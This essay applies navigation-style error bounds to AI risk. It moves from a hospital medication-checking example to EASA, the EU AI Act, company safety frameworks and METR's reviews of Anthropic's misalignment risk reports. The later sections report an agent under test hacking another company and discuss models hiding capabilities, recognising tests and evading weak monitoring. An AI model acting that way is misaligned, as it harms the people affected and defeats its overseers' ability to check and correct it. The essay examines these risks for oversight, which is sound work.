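Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to check whether a patient's medicines are safe together. A wrong answer costs $1,000,000 on average, and passing the case to a pharmacist costs $50. If the pharmacist never makes a mistake, Chow's rule gives the break-even error rate:

50 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 20,000

The hospital adopts this as its tolerance limit and requires 95% confidence. After 30,000 independent, realistic tests without an error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. This is above the limit, so the system is not allowed to operate. After 60,000 such tests without an error, the bound is one in 20,000 and the system is allowed to operate.

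The hospital could collect the other 30,000 results by letting the pharmacist handle every case while the system answers in the background. That costs $1.5 million. Whether waiting saves money depends on the system's true error rate, which nobody knows:

| True error rate | Expected cost of errors if the system handles 30,000 cases | Cost if the pharmacist handles them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
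| 1 in 20,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 |

At the lowest error rate in the table, the wait wastes $1.2 million. Even a system with that rate has only a 55% chance of completing 60,000 tests without an error.

A hospital that only wanted to minimise its expected cost would start using the system earlier. If it initially considered all error rates from 0 to 100% equally likely, the expected error rate after n tests without an error would be 1/(n + 2). This falls below the break-even rate of one in 20,000 after about 20,000 tests. After 30,000 tests, the expected cost of an answer from the system is about $33, compared with $50 for the pharmacist. But under the same starting assumption, there is a 22% chance that the true error rate is above the break-even rate.

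The bound-based rule therefore requires about three times as many tests as the expected-cost rule. Expected cost is usually the better guide for errors that a company can correct and pay for, because gains and losses even out over many cases. The extra caution makes more sense if an error can't be undone, if it harms people who don't share the savings, or if nobody can defend the starting assumption.

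At 77% confidence instead of 95%, the system would pass after 30,000 tests, so the hospital has to fix the confidence level in advance.

### The fallback makes mistakes too

Now suppose the pharmacist gives a wrong answer with probability q, and that these errors are as costly as the system's. Handing over then costs $50 + q · $1,000,000, and the break-even error rate for the system becomes:

1 in 20,000 + q

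| Pharmacist's error rate | Cost of handing over one case | Break-even error rate for the system | Tests needed without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 1 in 20,000 | About 60,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,050 | 1 in 950 | About 2,900 |

If the pharmacist is wrong once in 20,000 cases, the system may run after the first 30,000 tests. Stopping the system at that point would do considerable harm if the pharmacist is wrong once in 1,000 cases.

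The hospital also needs evidence of the pharmacist's error rate. Suppose an audit finds 5 errors in 5,000 cases, or one in 1,000. Just as it uses an upper bound for the system's error rate, a cautious hospital would use a lower bound for the pharmacist's, because overstating the pharmacist's errors would make the system's limit too lenient. The 95% lower bound is about one in 2,500. The system's break-even rate is then about one in 2,250, and showing that the system meets it takes about 6,700 tests without an error.

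The audit should cover the cases the system would hand over, since these may be harder than average. The $50 figure also applies only if a pharmacist is available. If the system stops for the whole hospital, patients may have to wait, and the delay could cost more than the pharmacist's time.

A poor AI system isn't acceptable just because its fallback is also poor. If both are wrong once in 1,000 cases, the calculation may favour the cheaper one, but patients would be better off if the hospital improved its pharmacy or had two people check the riskiest prescriptions. Similarly, a pilot who loses guidance can break off the landing instead of completing it by another bad method.

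### Who sets the limit?

In the example, the hospital counted the full cost of an error. If a company ran the system instead, paid the pharmacist's $50 and expected to pay only a tenth of the harm in compensation, its break-even rate would be $50 ÷ $100,000, or one in 2,000, ten times the hospital's. Patients would bear the rest of the risk, which is a strong reason for someone other than the operator to set the limit.

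Dietterich would identify a socially acceptable risk before designing a system. One example is a truck on a freeway, with an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask who decides which risks are tolerable. They argue that the hazards in AI safety commitments may not match society's concerns, and propose a systematic and open assessment across many applications.

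EASA, the European aviation regulator, is working on rules for learned components. Its second concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation to a later document. EASA asks applicants to monitor whether a model's inputs and outputs stay within specified limits, but doesn't prescribe one protection level that every learned component must compute. One worked case is a visual landing guidance system developed with Daedalean. EASA intends the paper to prepare applicants for future requirements, and says it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

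The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by imposing a legal duty to act. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system doesn't conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Organisations that use such a system must suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but generally lets them choose the figures.

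These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Before release, the Act requires the provider to show that the system conforms. After release, the duty to withdraw it begins when the provider has reason to think something is wrong. Outdated evidence alone might not give the provider such a reason, whereas a navigation receiver has to stop when it can no longer compute a valid error bound.

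### Thresholds at the leading AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models have their own safety frameworks, and many of the thresholds in them concern what a model can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Crossing such a threshold is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards, but not necessarily withdrawal. OpenAI, for instance, classified its Astra model as "Critical" in cybersecurity but still planned a wide release, according to the newsletter *AI #181*.

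A capability threshold can therefore work like the point at which an aircraft needs better instruments. To decide whether its safeguards are good enough, a company still needs a limit on the remaining risk and a way to show that the limit is met. Bloomfield and Rushby found little of either in the corporate and national frameworks they examined in 2024. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse, and none mentioned guards or other components that compensate for an unreliable model.

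The following year, the risk management organisation SaferAI rated companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, called writing the plans down a big step but said many companies were still far from what experts consider adequate.

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on argument than on fixed limits. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, describes flexibility and a "strong argument" as the policy's central design principles. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its leadership, board and oversight trust can veto major advances in capability. The commentary describes the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The policy also separates what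 Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should be required to do.

AI companies sometimes delay releases or slow development for safety reasons. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it would slow its model development after an AI agent under test hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also delayed a model release that week, citing a safety review.

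These decisions show that companies can make large sacrifices for safety. But OpenAI slowed down only after its agent had hacked someone, and Anthropic judged for itself when its safeguards were sufficient. Neither company had published a numerical bound and a limit that would have forced the decision.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August risk report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

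Anthropic supports its rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited misalignment. The safeguards include automated monitoring of how its staff use the models and measures that block some actions. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. The models may hide capabilities better than it believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or change their behaviour suddenly as they grow.

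In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of their safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version suggested to METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

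In navigation terms, Anthropic's and METR's best estimate is that the error is small, but METR does not think Anthropic has established a sufficient bound. A receiver in that position would stop, whereas Anthropic has kept its models in service. The comparison is imperfect because the risk estimate of "low" is not a number and Anthropic has not set a numerical limit for this risk.

There are reasons not to stop. METR's best guess agrees with Anthropic's, and withdrawing the models would take them away from everyone who relies on them. Many users would presumably switch to other companies' models, and nobody has published a convincing bound on the risk from those either. Amodei also argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. But every leading company could make that argument, and then none would ever stop. Aviation avoids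 this problem because one alert limit applies to all aircraft flying the same approach. An industry-wide limit could solve it for AI, and Amodei has called for governments to have the power to block model releases.

Limited capability is also a legitimate basis for a bound. The satellite formula allows for undetected faults, provided they can't do too much damage. Likewise, if a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, nobody would need to prove that it has good intentions. But this bound stops holding as models improve, so developers would have to establish it again for each model.

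METR has already raised doubts about another of Anthropic's safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

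The reviews also show how much outside validation depends on the company being reviewed. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and its feedback did not change their conclusions. For a later assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published version because it considered that evidence proprietary. Company policy still determines what access such evaluators get, and they have far less independence than bank examiners are required to have.

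Warnings about AI systems are also slow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed a gap in a safety classifier that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. AI monitoring may not need to be as fast as a WAAS warning, because a misaligned model might take weeks to do serious harm, but risk reports published every few months are too infrequent to serve as an alarm.

Anthropic could withdraw a model from some functions without shutting it down, just as WAAS kept its simpler approaches available during the 2003 storm. It could stop the model from working unsupervised on its own successors or on security systems, where misalignment could be catastrophic, and still let it answer ordinary questions. Anthropic would need to decide in advance what evidence each function requires and have somebody else ready to do the work.
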